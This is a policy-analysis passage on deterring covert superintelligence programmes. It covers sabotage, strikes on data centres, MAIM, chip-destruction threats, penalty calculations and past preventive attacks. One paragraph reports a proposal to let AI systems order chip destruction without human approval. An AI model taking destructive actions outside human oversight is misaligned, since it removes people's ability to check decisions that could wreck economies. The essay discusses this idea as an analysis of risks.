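The best-known example of cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. If an attack disabled 11% of a covert programme's chips and λ were 0.5, research would slow by about 6% (1 − 0.89^0.5). A 14-year programme would then take about ten months longer.

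Saboteurs could instead corrupt a model during training, but developers watch a model's performance closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy. *Refining MAIM* describes several war games in which teams playing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but never stopped either.

Strikes are quicker, but they destroy only the sites that the attackers have found. Suppose the programme has divided its chips equally among 20 sites. With λ at 0.5, destroying ten of them would slow its research by only 29%, and the attackers would have to destroy 15 to halve its speed. If the staff have copied the weights elsewhere, a finished model could also keep running on whatever chips survived.

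Before attacking, the consortium would want to know how advanced the AI was. If the programme were ten years from success, sanctions might be enough. If it had already finished, bombing the site where it trained its model might achieve very little.

### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

A threat can deter cheating in two ways. Deterrence by denial persuades a government that its programme would fail, for example because the other side would destroy its data centres. Deterrence by punishment persuades it that even a successful programme would leave it worse off, for example through the loss of foreign trade. MIRI points out that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but that it may not deter anyone unless failure is almost certain.

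In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies mainly on denial. States would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, covertly at first, and could escalate to missile strikes. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could retaliate. But Hendrycks and Khoja stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that MAIM depends on disrupting a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards. They hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify.

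In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely threats or force are to work if the United States is racing ahead and China wants to stop it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of success.

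That figure doesn't apply directly to a covert programme. China knows where the largest American data centres are, whereas the consortium would have to find its target first. But the consortium's members would have agreed beforehand that such a programme was a violation, which should make a response easier to justify.

MAIM could also conflict with other parts of an agreement. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters should oppose the strongest cybersecurity for AI developers, so that rivals can see what the developers are doing and sabotage it if necessary. But weaker security would make it easier for a covert programme to steal the consortium's model weights.

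### Plan A's threat to destroy declared chips

Plan A would deter cheating with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Chips built after the deal would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. In case somebody found a way around the codes, each country would also put its new data centres where the other could seize them. Kokotajlo's examples in the 80,000 Hours interview are American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. He expects the staff would destroy the chips rather than lose them to the other side.

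He wants the threat to be damaging enough that nobody would use it in a dispute over tariffs, but less likely to start a world war than missiles aimed at data centres outside Washington. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign countries, and that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Kokotajlo replies to the first point that other countries would probably volunteer in return for money or a say in how AI develops.

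In Forethought's critique, Davidson thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence works against the plan. Fear of retaliation stops the United States from launching a nuclear attack on Russia. Under Plan A, the same fear would stop it from destroying a cheat's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger lobbying against destruction on that scale.

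Kokotajlo accepts that a country might call the others' bluff. In his example, American companies announce that they have found a safe route to superintelligence, and other governments doubt it but are not frightened enough to wreck their economies. He still thinks this would be better than no deal, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and the other governments would have judged the risk tolerable.

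Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of both countries' industry.

Mutually assured compute destruction is also poorly suited to deterring a hidden programme, because it destroys declared chips. For a programme with 500,000 H100e in 2033, destroying everything built since the deal would cut the compute deficit from a factor of about 20,000 to about 200. The sponsor would suffer enormous economic damage, but its secret programme would be much better placed relative to everyone else. The threat makes more sense against a member that misuses its declared data centres.

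### Buried sites and unclear red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat for states to bury easily, but a covert programme could be smaller. Plan A's storyline puts one with 500,000 H100e under a hydroelectric power station. It would need about 500 MW, or much less with newer chips. Attackers who could not reach the chips might cut off the power instead, but the sponsor could repair the supply, and bombing a dam could drown people downstream.

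Deterrence also needs a red line, an action that everyone knows will trigger a response. MIRI argues that MAIM lacks a usable one, because AI improves gradually, so a rival can advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AIs doing fully automated research would clearly justify disruption. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

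This objection is weaker against a treaty. *Refining MAIM* recommends drawing the line much earlier, at chipmaking or at concentrations of computing power, and MIRI's draft treaty does this by making any large unregistered cluster a violation. But nobody will start a war over 20 unregistered chips. The parties would need to agree how to respond to 20 chips and how to respond to 200,000, or a cheater could expand slowly without ever provoking a serious response.

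### Escalation and the time left to act

If China or the United States were the cheat, a strike would hit the territory of a nuclear power. A September 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security suggested strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that critics widely called the idea reckless. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

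Delaney thinks China might hold back from attacking for fear of American retaliation. He suggests that governments that want the threat to be usable should put data centres in remote places, away from other military and civilian infrastructure. Starting with limited sabotage would also give both sides time to negotiate.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that states without agreed rules would be more likely to attack in a panic. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM in an open race, but it is less convincing under an agreement that is otherwise holding, where a strike based on mistaken intelligence could start the war the agreement was meant to prevent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack.

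The other danger is waiting too long. MIRI warns that automated AI research might advance too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

A covert programme's shortage of chips would give the consortium more time to respond. If the shortage slowed research by a factor of 14, even work that takes two weeks at full speed would take a little over six months. A member misusing its declared data centres would not be slowed in this way. Forethought worries that even a few days' delay in responding to such a member could be fatal, because it could copy its model weights elsewhere, disable the shutdown codes and send troops to defend its data centres.

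The programme's AI might also help its sponsor defend against an attack, so a strike that would have worked in the fifth year might fail in the seventh. The consortium should therefore prepare each response while it is still trying the previous one. If it imposed sanctions for three years and only then began planning sabotage, it could easily run out of time.

### Whether cheating would pay

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain from a successful covert programme, *L* what it would lose if the consortium caught and punished it, and *p* the chance of that happening before the programme succeeds. Cheating pays if

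(1 − *p*) · *G* > *p* · *L*

so the penalty has to be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the gain. The next table uses a 10% annual chance of detection and assumes that the consortium can always stop a programme it decides to punish. The last column shows what happens if it loses its nerve half the time and lets the programme finish.

| Time the programme needs | Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the consortium always acts | If it acts half the time |
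|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 77% | 0.3 × the gain | 1.6 × the gain |
| 7 years | 52% | 0.9 × the gain | 2.8 × the gain |
| 3.5 years | 31% | 2.2 × the gain | 5.5 × the gain |
| 14 months | 12% | 7.6 × the gain | 16 × the gain |

Denial raises *p*, the chance that cheating fails, and punishment raises *L*, the loss from being caught. Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND researchers' objection that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. The calculation supports this objection. If being caught cost a government only $20 billion worth of chips and it valued success at $1 trillion, cheating would be worthwhile unless the chance of failure was above 98%.

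Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful if it slows a determined rival, makes the rival spend money on defences and reveals the rival's intentions. That may be enough to gain time in an open race. But to deter a secret programme with a good chance of finishing undetected, the consortium would need to add a large punishment to the threat.

### Whether shared fear removes the incentive

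A government might also refrain from cheating because it feared its own AI. Suppose it believed that losing control of superintelligence would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. It would then prefer not to build superintelligence if it put the chance of losing control above about 9% (1/11), even if nobody could catch it cheating. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues. If the government thought losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold would rise to 50%.

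One objection is that frightened governments would just agree on a lower ceiling and then cheat on that. We can test this with a small model. Suppose each extra unit of capability gives both countries a benefit worth 2, and gives a country that develops it secretly another 3 in power over its rival. Each unit also adds a danger to each country equal to *k* times the current level of capability. The best ceiling for both is 2/*k*, where the danger from the next unit equals the shared benefit. A cheat gains 5 from each unit, so it would prefer to continue to 5/*k*.

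| Fear of AI (*k*) | Agreed ceiling | Level a cheat would prefer | Cheat's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |

The objection is correct that some incentive to cheat always remains. But as fear increases, a cheat has less to gain and would stop sooner. An expected penalty of 1 would deter cheating in the last row but not in the others.

The result depends on the parties sharing the fear. If they set the ceiling at 0.4 but one government privately had a *k* of 1, it would still want to reach 5, and cheating would be worth about 10.6 to it. This could happen. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't currently take the risk of losing control very seriously, and that they might sign a deal simply because they expected to lose the race. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion argued that governments would need to be much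 more worried about AI to leave superintelligence unused when a rival could secretly run it than to sign the deal.

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose whether to speed up AI development at the expense of safety. They tend to speed up if being first is worth more than the perceived risk. If the risk is greater, they might still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI and that both see the same risks, so it can't show what would happen under a halt or when one side is less afraid. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create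 conditions for cooperation.

### What preventive attacks have achieved

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Governments have been tempted several times to go to war to deny a rival nuclear weapons.

In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace". President Truman's administration disowned the speech and never attacked. Before the Soviet test, the United States had few bombs and poor information about Soviet nuclear sites. In July 1949, a month before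 the test, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. Historians disagree about whether Iraq could have made material for a bomb there while French technicians and international inspectors were watching. Afterwards Saddam Hussein switched to secret uranium enrichment, and by a common estimate the programme's scientific staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began almost ten years later, but the attack had replaced a reactor that inspectors could visit with a larger programme they didn't know about.

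Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 was more successful. North Korea had helped build the reactor, which was nearly complete. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president to avoid retaliating. Syria cleared the site, and nobody has found evidence that it rebuilt the reactor. But Syria depended heavily on foreign help and was fighting a civil war by 2011, so a state with its own chip industry might recover much more easily.

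In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The strikes damaged the plants but left outsiders knowing less about what remained, because Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

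In all three attacks, the target was a known site in a country without nuclear weapons. Neither would be true of a covert Chinese or American programme. Unless there is evidence that the consortium destroyed most of the chips and the copied weights, an assessor should treat even a successful strike as a delay of perhaps one or two years. The consortium would have that time to get inspectors in or catch up, probably with less information than it had before the attack.
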